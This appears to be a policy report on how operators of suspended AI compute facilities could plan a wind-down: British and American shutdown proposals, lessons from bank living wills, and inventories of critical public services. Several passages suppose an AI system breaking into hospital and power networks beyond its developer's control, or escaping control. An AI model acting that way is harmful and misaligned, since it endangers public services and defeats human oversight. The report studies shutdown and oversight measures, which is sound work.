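# Wind-down plans for suspended compute facilities: moving customers, protecting public services and securing model weights

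## What suspending a compute facility means and who could order it

A wind-down plan is a company's advance plan for stopping a facility in an orderly way. A compute facility is a large data center, or a group of them on one site, that trains or runs AI models. Its operator would use the plan if a government ordered a suspension, meaning a temporary stop after which the facility might be allowed to restart. The idea comes from banking, where regulators make large banks write "living wills" that explain how the bank could fail without wider damage. No known law or bill requires anything similar of companies that run compute facilities. Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed ways to stop dangerous AI systems, which in Britain include switching off whole data centers. Those proposals deal with the order to stop, and hardly at all with the people and organizations that depend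 on the site.

### Who is inside a large AI data center

A large AI data center may involve several companies, each holding a contract with the next. The owner has the land, the buildings and often the connection to the power grid, and may be a property company or an investment fund with no computer staff. The operator runs the site, including power, cooling, guards and repairs. If governments licensed compute facilities, the operator would hold the license, so an order to suspend would go to the operator first. A cloud provider installs computers and rents out time on them. An AI developer rents a large block of that time to train its models and answer its users' requests. Ordinary customers, such as retailers, banks, hospitals and government departments, also run programs and store data there, sometimes without knowing which building their data is in.

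One company can fill several of these roles. A big cloud provider may own its sites, operate them and develop AI models. The division still matters for a suspension because each role controls something different. An operator can cut the power to a hall full of machines, a cloud provider can stop one customer's programs while leaving other customers' programs running, and a developer can withdraw a single model. An order that goes to the operator alone will tend to stop everybody, because the operator controls the power supply.

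Some of the people who depend on a facility have no contract with anyone inside it. For example, a clinic might buy dictation software from a small firm that sends each recording to an AI developer's model, which runs on rented machines in a facility the clinic has never heard of. The clinic's dictation software would stop working if that facility were suspended.

Governments may not know how much they depend on particular cloud providers. In a House of Commons debate on 16 June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, described seven years of written questions about how far the British government depends on Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers. Onwurah told the House that nobody in government tracks the figure. The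 competition regulator estimates that the two companies hold 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market. Another MP, Victoria Collins, cited a figure of about 55% for the share of central government organizations with more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. These numbers cover cloud computing in general, not AI facilities, so they can't show how much of the public sector would stop if one AI site did. But Onwurah's account suggests that a minister who had to decide quickly whether to suspend a site would have no ready list of its users.

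The example facility is a fictional site, described in round numbers, that draws 200 megawatts and holds 100,000 AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run models. One frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) uses 60% of the capacity (60,000 chips), commercial customers use 30% (30,000), and public bodies use 10% (10,000). If power use follows the same split, the public bodies account for about 20 megawatts. Customers keep 400 petabytes of data on the site (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the lines leaving it can carry 4 terabits per second.

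An emergency that starts in the developer's 60% of the site would be a reason to stop the developer, but the customers using the other 40% would not be involved. The public bodies' 10% is only a rough guide to what the public would lose in a suspension, since some of those bodies' work could wait for months, while a commercial customer in the 30% might be running the software behind an ambulance service.

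### How suspension differs from closure and from insolvency

Suspension differs from permanent closure because the data center may reopen. When a company closes a data center for good, customers have to leave, the company sells or scraps the machines, and nobody needs to keep anything in working order. During a suspension, customers have to decide whether to pay for a move that may prove unnecessary or wait in the hope that the facility reopens. The operator has to keep the machines, the staff and the customers' data ready for work to resume, while earning little or nothing from them.

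Bank living wills are meant for something closer to insolvency than to suspension. An insolvent operator has run out of money, but its machines still work. Whoever takes charge of the company for its creditors will often want to keep the facility running, because it then earns money and is easier to sell. A suspended operator may have plenty of money but is forbidden to run its machines. An operator with large debts and no revenue could also become insolvent a few months into a suspension, and a plan that assumed the company would stay solvent would then fail partway.

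A suspension can also be partial. An official might order a stop to one model, one customer's use or all training of new models, rather than to the whole site. For those outside the developer's 60% of the example facility, the scope of the order probably matters more than anything else in it.

### Three lengths of notice

How much an operator can do for its customers depends mostly on how much time it has. Three cases cover most of the range. They are meant for planning, and no statute defines them. The reasons given for each are invented but plausible.

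In an emergency, such as an AI system on the site breaking into hospital and power company networks when the developer cannot stop it, the operator has only hours to act. With its outgoing lines full for six hours, the example facility could send out about 11 petabytes, under 3% of what its customers store there. Most customers would be notified and lose service. Any protection for them must already be in place, either as a second copy elsewhere or as a small part of the site that the operator can safely leave running.

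A short-notice suspension gives the operator days to weeks to wind down. For example, an inspector might find that intruders have had access to the systems that store model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it), and a regulator might decide that the site must stop until the operator has rebuilt its security. With no attack in progress, the regulator could allow some time, but would not want to wait until next year. At full speed, moving all 400 petabytes out of the example facility would take a little over nine days. Three weeks' notice would therefore be enough to move everything, if the operator had somewhere to send it, but five days would not.

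A scheduled suspension gives the operator months to prepare. For example, a government might set a deadline for every large facility to meet a new security standard, and an operator might be on course to miss it. Or several governments might agree to pause the training of larger models from the start of a given quarter. With that much notice, contracts, a lack of spare capacity at other providers, and customers who put off deciding what to do are more likely to cause problems than the transfer itself.

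A plan written only for emergencies would consist mainly of a way to switch the facility off. An operator can help its customers when a suspension allows more time. In those cases, a government might also hold back from acting, or act too late, if it did not know what a stop would disrupt.

### The British "last-resort" amendment

Britain has drafted detailed text for a power to suspend. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would extend the country's cyber security regulations to new sectors, including data centers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through its Commons committee, told the committee that the definition uses a site's capacity as a proxy for how essential it is, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Smaller sites that supply essential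 services could be covered by separate rules on critical suppliers.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 to this bill, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Subsection (1) would allow ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that a data center uses or deploys. The powers would exist only if ministers made those regulations.

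The trigger is an "AI security or operational emergency", and it has three parts. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised the security or operation of relevant network and information systems; that the use or operation of a data center's AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously; and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of these:

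- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defense or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

Only an emergency would meet this high bar. A security flaw that nobody has yet exploited probably would not, and neither would a missed deadline for a new standard. Under the definitions, an AI system is "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or the providers of essential services, have access to it. On a plain reading, this excludes a model still in training that no outsider can use, however dangerous it is. The trigger does cover systems that hospitals and utilities already rely on, and switching one of those off could itself cause the first harm on the list.

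Under subsection (4), regulations would have to require operators of data centers that train, deploy or operate AI systems to prepare for a shutdown. Operators would need the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel through which the Secretary of State could reach them. They would also have to hold regular emergency exercises to make sure that a direction "can be received safely and implemented". Before a site could resume operations, there would have to be a post-mortem, with a report of the incident and measures to prevent it from happening again. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that someone was committing or about to commit that offense, regulations could allow officials to close the premises and turn the systems off themselves.

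The checks on the minister come afterwards. Within seven days of giving a direction, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament explaining the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials had used the step-in powers, the Secretary of State would also have to give the operator or provider written reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. As drafted, the right to apply covers the use of the step-in powers but not the original direction to shut down. It is also given only to "the operator or provider", so a hospital whose records were on the site would have no express right to go to court.

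The clause does not require anyone to move customers, warn them, keep critical public services running or return data. An operator could comply fully and still cut off the example facility's commercial and public customers without telling them anything. The omission is understandable, since Sobel wrote the clause for a catastrophe, but it means the exercises would test only whether the site can stop, and not what happens to everyone else when it does. Regulations could presumably require a wind-down plan without any change to the clause, because subsection (4) introduces its list of requirements with the word "including". This is an inference from the drafting, and none of the sponsors proposed it in the text.

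The obvious objection to a power over whole sites is that stopping one developer's model could also cut off a payroll company, a university and a benefits office that rent machines in the same building. The clause partly addresses this, because it would allow the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of an AI system without shutting down the data center. But the narrower order works only if someone on the site can isolate the system from those of other customers and can be trusted to have done so. In an emergency where intruders or the AI system itself might have taken over the site's controls, officials may not believe that the system has been isolated, and may shut down the whole building. The objection is a good one against an unprepared shutdown, but it is much weaker where the operator has already worked out and tested which parts of the site can be shut down separately.

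The power is not law. The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 alongside many other amendments. Three went to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), including a call for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 255 votes to 77. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers that would extend to shutting down data centers and called them a "vital safety net", as Kelly reported in September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The bill was still passing between the two Houses at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*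 (2026).

The government proposed its own powers, which would apply to a facility's customers. Amendments tabled by Baroness Lloyd of Effra in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let the Secretary of State direct a provider of essential services to stop using, or to disable, another company's goods, services or facilities where their use creates a risk to national security. Such a direction could force a power company to stop using a compute facility that was otherwise running normally. The amendments are more careful about timing than NC12. Each direction must allow a reasonable period for whatever it requires, and the Secretary of State must consult both the customer and the vendor where practicable, unless national security prevents it. The Secretary of State could also forbid the recipient to disclose that the direction exists, in which case the customer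 would have to find a new provider without explaining why the move was urgent.

In October the government added an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

Another part of the bill would incidentally help with wind-down planning. According to Business Quarter, data center operators would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and then identify the customers it had probably harmed and keep them informed. To do that, an operator needs an up-to-date list of customers and their contact details, which is also the first thing a wind-down plan needs. However, the duty covers cyber incidents, not official orders to stop.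 And because operators would notify customers after the full report, the notice could arrive three days into an emergency suspension.

### American proposals

The nearest US precedent is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law. It would have required developers, before they began training a very expensive AI model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of it. Companies running large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate such models. That kind of shutdown is narrower than suspending a whole site because it would not have affected other customers.

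Unlike NC12, the bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it did not require the developer to find out beforehand which services depended on the model or to arrange a substitute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package of AI bills takes a different approach. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of two of the bills, neither bill includes a power to suspend a facility. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency could test the model and offer guidance, but it could not block the release or require a fix. A developer that refused access would face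 a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the guidance. The fine would put pressure on the developer to withdraw the model, but a company that could afford it could keep the model available.

The companion bill on data centers would apply to any site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, so it would cover the example facility, which has eight times that demand. The operator would have to report electricity and water use, backup generation and fuel stored on site to federal agencies, which would publish the information every year. Some of this information, especially on backup power, would help a regulator plan for a suspension. The reporting duties that King & Spalding lists do not include who the customers are or what they run. The firm thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of the congressional session.

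Governments can also cut off people's access to AI without suspending a compute facility. In the June debate, Onwurah cited the US government's decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as a reason for Britain to worry about services it does not control. For a customer who depended on the model, the effect would have been much the same as if the data center had shut down.

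*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States currently have a quick and lawful way to cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped control. An American suspension would therefore depend heavily on the operator's cooperation, at least for the first hours or days. An operator has fewer reasons to stall if it has already agreed with a regulator how it would stop and knows which customers it must look after while it does.

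## How bank living wills work and how they have performed

Large American banks have had to write living wills, officially called resolution plans, since 2012. "Resolution" means selling, reorganizing or closing a company that has failed. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, ordinary bankruptcy proved a poor way to deal with a huge financial company, because the damage could spread to other companies and markets long before a court had finished its work. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the largest financial companies to write these plans.

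### Two sets of American rules

A big bank usually belongs to a group, in which a holding company owns the bank that takes deposits and often other businesses, such as a securities dealer. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act covers the whole group. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of insured banks when they fail, has a separate rule that covers only the bank.

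The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) requires section 165(d) plans from companies including "global systemically important" banks, whose failure would do the most damage, and other bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. Foreign banks of that size with American operations must file too. Each company must explain how it could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without serious harm to the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. The eight largest American banks file every two years and the others every three. As of the latest round, 79 companies had to file, according to *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

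The FDIC's rule for insured banks also dates from 2012. The agency tightened it after three large banks failed in 2023. *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (FDIC, 2024) contains the current text. Banks with $100 billion or more in assets must file a full plan, and those with $50 billion to $100 billion must file a shorter set of information.

Under section 165(d), a company explains how it would wind itself up, while under the FDIC's rule, a bank supplies what the FDIC would need to wind it up.

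### What goes into a plan

A section 165(d) plan starts from the company's critical operations, meaning those whose failure or interruption would threaten the financial stability of the United States. Processing payments for hundreds of other banks might be one. The company must have a method for identifying these operations that considers how important a market is and how much that market depends on the company. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do their own review at least every six years and can add operations the company left out. The company can ask them to reconsider.

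The plan must then show which legal entities carry out each critical operation. Bankruptcy courts deal with companies rather than business lines, and a large banking group contains many companies. If one subsidiary holds the contracts for a payments business, another employs its staff and a third owns its computers, the bankruptcy of any one of them could stop the payments. Under the rule, a subsidiary or foreign office is a "material entity" if it matters to a critical operation, a main line of business or the resolution itself.

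A bank's companies share much of what keeps it running, including staff, buildings and software. Section 165(d) plans must include a detailed inventory of the main management computer systems, with the legal owner or licensor of each and the parts of the business that rely on it. The FDIC's rule goes into more detail on contracts, requiring a bank to identify its critical services, their providers, and any contract that purports to let the supplier stop work or change its prices when the bank fails. The bank must also identify its key staff by job title and recommend a way to keep them.

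The failure strategy explains what would happen to each company in the group. The eight largest American banks all use "single point of entry", in which only the holding company goes into bankruptcy and the main subsidiaries stay open. Most of the other companies that file full plans expect the holding company to go to bankruptcy court, the FDIC to take over the bank, and other subsidiaries to fail separately.

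The FDIC's 2024 rule makes a "bridge bank" the default strategy for an insured bank. The agency sets up this temporary bank to keep the business going while it looks for buyers. A bank can propose another strategy if it can show that the alternative would work better, but it may not base its plan on a sale over the weekend when the bank closes.

A holding company must also file for bankruptcy while it still has enough cash and capital to support its subsidiaries. If it files too late, the subsidiaries run out of money and the strategy fails. The company must therefore be able to calculate, during a crisis, how much cash and capital each subsidiary will need and for how long.

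Regulators also require a section 165(d) plan to allow for failure in severe economic conditions and not to rely on extraordinary government support. The plan must estimate how long each important step will take, describe its own weaknesses, and report the results of any exercises the company has held. The company's board of directors must approve it.

### When regulators reject a plan

If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both decide that a section 165(d) plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they send the company a written list of the deficiencies. The company usually has 90 days to submit a revised plan. If the revision doesn't fix the deficiencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* allows the agencies to impose stricter requirements for capital, borrowing or cash reserves, or to restrict the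 company's growth and activities. The agencies could eventually order the company to sell parts of its business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*.

Lesser weaknesses count as "shortcomings", which a company can usually leave until its next plan. Telling a shortcoming from a deficiency takes judgment. GAO examined the agencies' internal papers on 27 plans and found that staff considered the nature of a weakness, its possible effect, and how likely that effect was. A bank faces the more serious consequences of a deficiency only if the boards of both agencies agree that there is one. If they disagree, the weakness becomes a shortcoming. If they disagree over whether it is even a shortcoming, the letter mentions it but makes no formal finding.

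### Twelve years of reviews

Some of the early plans ran to tens of thousands of pages, yet regulators judged the plans of all 11 of the largest firms inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The regulators told those firms to submit better plans in 2015 or face enforcement.

In April 2016, the two agencies jointly rejected the 2015 plans of five banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Four of them satisfied the agencies with revisions that October, ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported. Wells Fargo had corrected its governance, but the agencies were still unhappy with its shared services and its "legal entity rationalization", which means organizing a group into subsidiaries that a court could deal with separately. The agencies restricted the growth of the bank's international and nonbank business, and lifted the restrictions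 in April 2017 after accepting another revision.

The episode is the best evidence that the penalties work. A restriction on growth, which is much milder than a forced sale, was enough to make one of the country's largest banks complete the missing work within months. A bank can write a persuasive strategy without knowing which subsidiary employs the people who run its computers. Regulators caught this problem at Wells Fargo because they required both the strategy and that kind of operational detail.

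Serious findings have become rare since then. GAO counted 20 deficiencies in plans filed from 2013 to 2023. Eighteen were in those five plans from 2015, and the other two were in a foreign bank's 2021 plan. The agencies found 86% of all weaknesses, large and small, in plans filed by 2015. The most common problems concerned cash and operations. In May 2026, the agencies reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026). They also decided that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed weaknesses in how their 2023 plans handled derivatives.

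Reviewers' findings have fallen either because the plans improved or because the reviewers became more lenient. Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured" as both sides learned. Regulators relaxed the regime in 2019, when they exempted many companies with less than $250 billion in assets and let the rest file less often. One member of the FDIC's board voted against the change and said it would "significantly weaken" what Congress had required, according to regreport.info's *In another split, FDIC Board approves new ‘living wills’ submission requirements* (2019). But most of the fall in findings came before 2019, so that change can't explain it. A clean review means only that a plan looks workable on paper. None of the eight banks has failed since the reviews began, so their plans haven't been tested in a real failure.

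Investors seem to have taken the plans seriously. In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, a 2018 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina compared banks that had to write living wills with a statistical stand-in built from banks that did not. They estimated that the requirement raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of its total funding costs. They attributed this to investors becoming less confident of a government rescue and wanting a higher return for the risk. Other reforms arrived in the same years, so the effect is hard to isolate. The study also doesn't show whether the plans would work, because it measured only what investors expected.

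### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors whose balances exceeded the insurance limit withdrew money faster than at any earlier bank failure. It had filed a resolution plan with the FDIC a few months before, but the agency had not finished reviewing it or sent any comments. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had never filed a plan because its first was not due until June.

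The government caused part of the delay. The FDIC stopped collecting plans from insured banks in 2018 while it reconsidered its rule, and the larger banks did not start filing again until December 2022. Silicon Valley Bank's parent, with assets of roughly $210 billion, did not have to write a section 165(d) plan because the 2019 changes had exempted companies of its size.

The FDIC later concluded that it had lacked information it needed to sell Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. It had no chance to look for buyers before they closed, so it put both into bridge banks. First Republic Bank, which also ran into trouble that March, managed its cash for several more weeks. That gave the FDIC time to find a buyer, and it sold the whole bank on 1 May without a bridge bank. A few extra weeks would also matter a great deal for a suspended compute facility.

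The government also gave help that companies are not supposed to count on in their living wills. On 12 March, the Treasury Secretary approved an exception so that the FDIC did not have to use the cheapest way of dealing with Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The FDIC then protected all their depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. Other banks covered the extra cost through a special fee, which they finished paying in March 2026.

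Credit Suisse is a more awkward case, because regulators had designed resolution planning for banks like it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had reviewed the 2018 plan for its American operations and found shortcomings but no deficiencies, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FRB and FDIC Cast a Critical Eye on Resolution Plans*. When customers lost confidence in the bank in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged over a weekend for its rival UBS to buy it, with public support, instead of putting it through resolution.

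These cases show that a plan must reach the people who will use it, in a form they can absorb within hours. An official with a short list of hospital systems and the engineers' phone numbers would be better prepared for an emergency suspension than one with a thousand unread pages. The cases do not show that planning is useless. Silicon Valley Bank's plan was never properly tested, because nobody had finished reading it, and ministers who choose a merger may simply think it the safer option at the time.

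### The FDIC's second thoughts

The FDIC has since come to a similar view about long plans. On 25 June 2026 its board proposed to remove more than half of what its rule requires banks to submit. Banks would no longer have to invent a failure scenario, develop a strategy for it or estimate what their businesses would sell for. The FDIC would stop judging whether submissions are credible and would check only that each meets the requirements "in all material respects", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). Directors would not have to approve the submission. The FDIC would also end mandatory tests of what a bank can do. A separate proposal would offer a discount on insurance fees to banks that pass a voluntary test of how fast they can assemble documents for a buyer.

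Banks would still have to provide operating information, and in some areas the FDIC wants more of it. They would have to supply a map of their computer systems and the time of day they stop processing deposits and loans. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the agency needs those times to know when it can halt or redirect payments. Banks would also have to identify key employees who also work for another company in the group.

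Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, has argued for this since the 2023 failures. ABA Banking Journal reported that in a June speech Hill was "skeptical of the value of requiring institutions to prepare lengthy narrative plans" about hypothetical failures. On this view, banks fail in ways their plans don't describe, and the FDIC would have to do its own analysis anyway. Some banks and their advisers had also complained that "credible" is a subjective standard that regulators could apply differently from year to year.

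Jonathan Gould, who heads another banking regulator and sits on the FDIC's board, supported the proposal but said it "does not fully address" his concerns. He doubts that the FDIC has the legal authority to demand these plans at all and thinks they give it "backdoor" influence over how banks organize themselves, according to Patomak's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

Cost savings are a weaker argument for the changes. The FDIC expects them to save banks $67.8 million in total, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). That is an average of about $1.4 million for each of the 48 banks the rule now covers, all of which have at least $50 billion in assets.

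*FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reported at the end of August that the proposal had a mixed reception. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, still supports resolution planning and wants authorities to concentrate on making it work in practice. The FDIC's own explanation of its 2024 rule contains much of the case against the new proposal. The agency argued then that its strategies benefit from a bank's knowledge of its own business and of the obstacles to an orderly resolution. Under the proposal, a bank would still describe how it relies on its sister companies, but it would not have to work out what would go wrong if they disappeared, which someone needs to do before the weekend of a failure.

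The proposal does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the FDIC had already waived the filings due in October 2026 and in 2027, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). The proposal would not change section 165(d). The Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) reports that the agencies published letters on another 15 organizations' plans under that section in September. But the FDIC expects to talk to the Federal Reserve about "reconsidering elements" of the section 165(d) process, according to *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*.

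The argument about paperwork also applies to compute facilities, where a regulator should ask for customer lists, system maps and contact details before long written plans. But the operator should still write the strategy. The FDIC can drop the banks' strategies because its own staff would take over a failed bank and have done so many times. No government has a similar team for data centers, so if the operator doesn't work out the order in which to stop things and which customers to move first, probably nobody will.

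### Solvent exit in Britain

British regulators have a kind of planning that suits a suspended operator better, because it is for companies that can still pay their bills. Since October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has required smaller banks and building societies to prepare for a "solvent exit". In a solvent exit, the firm remains solvent and its directors stay in charge while it stops taking deposits, repays its depositors or transfers them to another firm, and gives up its banking license.

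In normal times, each firm keeps a solvent exit analysis that covers the steps it would take, the obstacles, the resources it would need, how it would communicate with customers and others, and who would make the decisions. The analysis also lists early signs that the firm might have to leave the market. If an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm writes a detailed execution plan for the circumstances it faces. This avoids some of the problem Hill complains about, because firms don't write the detailed plan for a hypothetical case.

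Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, expects something similar of firms that are not banks, such as investment managers and payment companies. In its guidance on wind-down planning, it asks firms to consider which events could end their business, how closing would affect their customers, and which staff and suppliers they would need until the end. Investment firms must also hold enough money to close in an orderly way.

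An operator could use the two-stage model for a scheduled suspension with few changes. It could keep a short analysis on file and, with months of notice, write the detailed plan once the date was known. With less notice, it would have to write that plan in days. In an emergency there would be no time to write it, so the short analysis would have to include the steps for the first hours. The indicators would also need to change. A small bank watches its own profits and cash, but an operator would have to watch for problems such as a serious security finding that it couldn't fix by the regulator's deadline.

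A solvent exit is also permanent and normally the firm's own decision. The firm wants its customers to leave and can set the pace, whereas the operator of a suspended facility wants its customers back.

### Where the bank analogy holds

The inventories are the most useful parts of a living will. A compute operator could list the machines, software, contracts and staff that each critical public service depends on, much as a bank traces a critical operation to its subsidiaries. The operator could also apply the bank rules on suppliers directly. For example, a cooling maintenance contract might let the supplier leave when the site stops earning money, and the operator should find that clause before a suspension.

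The rules on assumptions would also be worth copying. A bank's plan can't rely on a government rescue or on finding a buyer over a weekend. Similarly, an operator's plan shouldn't assume that other providers will happen to have room or that the government will lend it machines. The FDIC points out that the larger a bank is, the fewer buyers could take it over. The same is probably true of compute facilities, since few other providers could absorb the customers of a 200-megawatt site.

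Regulators could also refuse to let an operator add more chips until it had an acceptable wind-down plan, which would closely resemble the 2016 restrictions on Wells Fargo. No government has proposed this for compute facilities, but it would put pressure on an operator without hurting its existing customers.

### Where it breaks down

When one bank takes over another's deposits, it mostly receives records, along with loans and other assets to match. A small bank can therefore close on a Friday and open under another name on Monday, with its customers' cards still working. A suspended facility's workloads, by contrast, can move only if another operator has suitable chips free, with the power and cooling to run them.

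At the example facility, the customers other than the frontier developer use 40,000 chips. Copying their data would also be slow, because the site's outgoing lines could carry only about 86 petabytes over a weekend, a little over a fifth of the 400 stored there. A receiving provider that signed a contract on Friday night would not have the data by Monday morning, and probably not the machines either.

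Outside institutions also protect bank customers. When a bank fails, its regulator closes it and the FDIC becomes the receiver, taking legal control from the managers. The FDIC can sell the business or keep it open. The Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay for, covers insured depositors if the bank's assets fall short. A compute customer has no such fund or receiver and would have only whatever its contract promised and the plan provided.

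Without a receiver, the government would have to rely on an operator that may be rich, convinced that the order is wrong, and challenging it in court. It would still need the operator's engineers, because they know which machines serve which customers and how to stop the site without damaging it. The British amendment would let officials enter a site and turn systems off if an operator disobeyed. But keeping a small part of the site running for an ambulance service while shutting down the rest is far harder than switching machines off, and officials could not do it without help.

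A regulator has some power over a solvent operator, because fines can hurt a profitable company even though they mean little to a bankrupt one, and because the operator needs the regulator's permission to restart. A law could make that permission depend partly on how the operator treated its customers during the suspension. This suggestion is an inference with no precedent in the bank rules, where the failed company rarely comes back.

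The operator's wish to reopen creates another conflict, because customers who move to a competitor might never return. The operator may therefore benefit from a slow transfer, and could delay data exports or keep telling customers that the order will be lifted next week. A bank's receiver has reason to move quickly, because depositors left in doubt will leave and the business will lose value.

Banks and compute operators also have different incentives when they name critical services. Each critical operation brings a bank more planning and closer supervision, so a bank has reason to keep its list short, and the American rules let it ask for items to be removed. A compute operator might prefer a long list, because a minister would find it harder to suspend a site the more hospitals and emergency services appeared to depend on it. A regulator would therefore have to ask those services what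 was critical rather than rely on the operator's word.

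## Finding and protecting the critical public services a facility hosts

An operator can protect critical public services during a suspension only if it knows which ones its facility hosts. A cloud provider knows who pays for each machine, how much power the machine draws and how much data passes in and out. The provider often doesn't know what the machine is for, because customers install their own programs and encrypt their data. For example, the software that sorts a hospital's brain scans may look the same on an invoice as the software that drafts its press releases.

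The method described here is a proposal, not existing law. Much of it comes from South Korea, where a fire in 2025 stopped hundreds of government computer systems at once.

### Building the inventory

The simplest way to find critical services is to ask customers. When a customer signs a contract, and once a year afterwards, the operator could require it to declare any service whose interruption would soon harm the public. For each service, the customer would state how long it could safely be down, how many chips it uses and what other systems it needs, and would give a phone number that someone answers at night.

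Customers that resell computing would have to ask their own customers the same questions, since the operator may have no contract with them. UKCloud, a British cloud company that served only the public sector, collapsed in 2022. Its customers included a software firm that supplied the National Health Service (NHS), as Trendall reported in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (2022).

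Customers will misjudge how important some of their systems are. When the South Korean government graded 15,033 public computer systems by importance in 2026, each agency proposed grades for its own systems. A review committee then raised some grades and lowered others, according to Lee's *Public Information Systems Reclassified* (2026). An agency may overrate a system because a high grade brings money for protecting it, or underrate one because nobody there has thought about what would happen without it.

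The operator therefore needs a second list of critical services, from someone other than its customers. The Korean register is one model. A health regulator could also ask each hospital which outside computing its urgent services rely on, and compare the answers with the operator's list. If a service appeared on only one of the lists, someone would need to find out why.

Both lists must be available when the site is offline. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea. Officials first counted 647 stopped systems. They established that the number was 709 only on 9 October, after engineers had restored the center's own management system, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The government had managed a national emergency for 13 days with 62 systems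 missing from its list, which a printed copy in another building would have prevented.

The most reliable check is to switch something off and see what stops. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned utility, cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning to find out whether its recovery site can take over within the target of four hours. A representative of the utility described these drills to South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, whose *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) sets out the government's response to the fire. The representative said the drills interrupt real services, so they happen only if the head of the organization wants them. The committee's plan requires agencies that have a recovery system to run a realistic drill at least once a year.

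An operator could start with a smaller test, such as disconnecting one customer for ten minutes at a quiet hour, with the customer's agreement, and noting who calls. A regulator would need the legal right to require such tests. Five months before the Daejeon fire, an official at the center turned away fire safety inspectors on the ground that the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). An operator guarding valuable model weights could easily give the same reason.

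### Ranking services by how long they can be down

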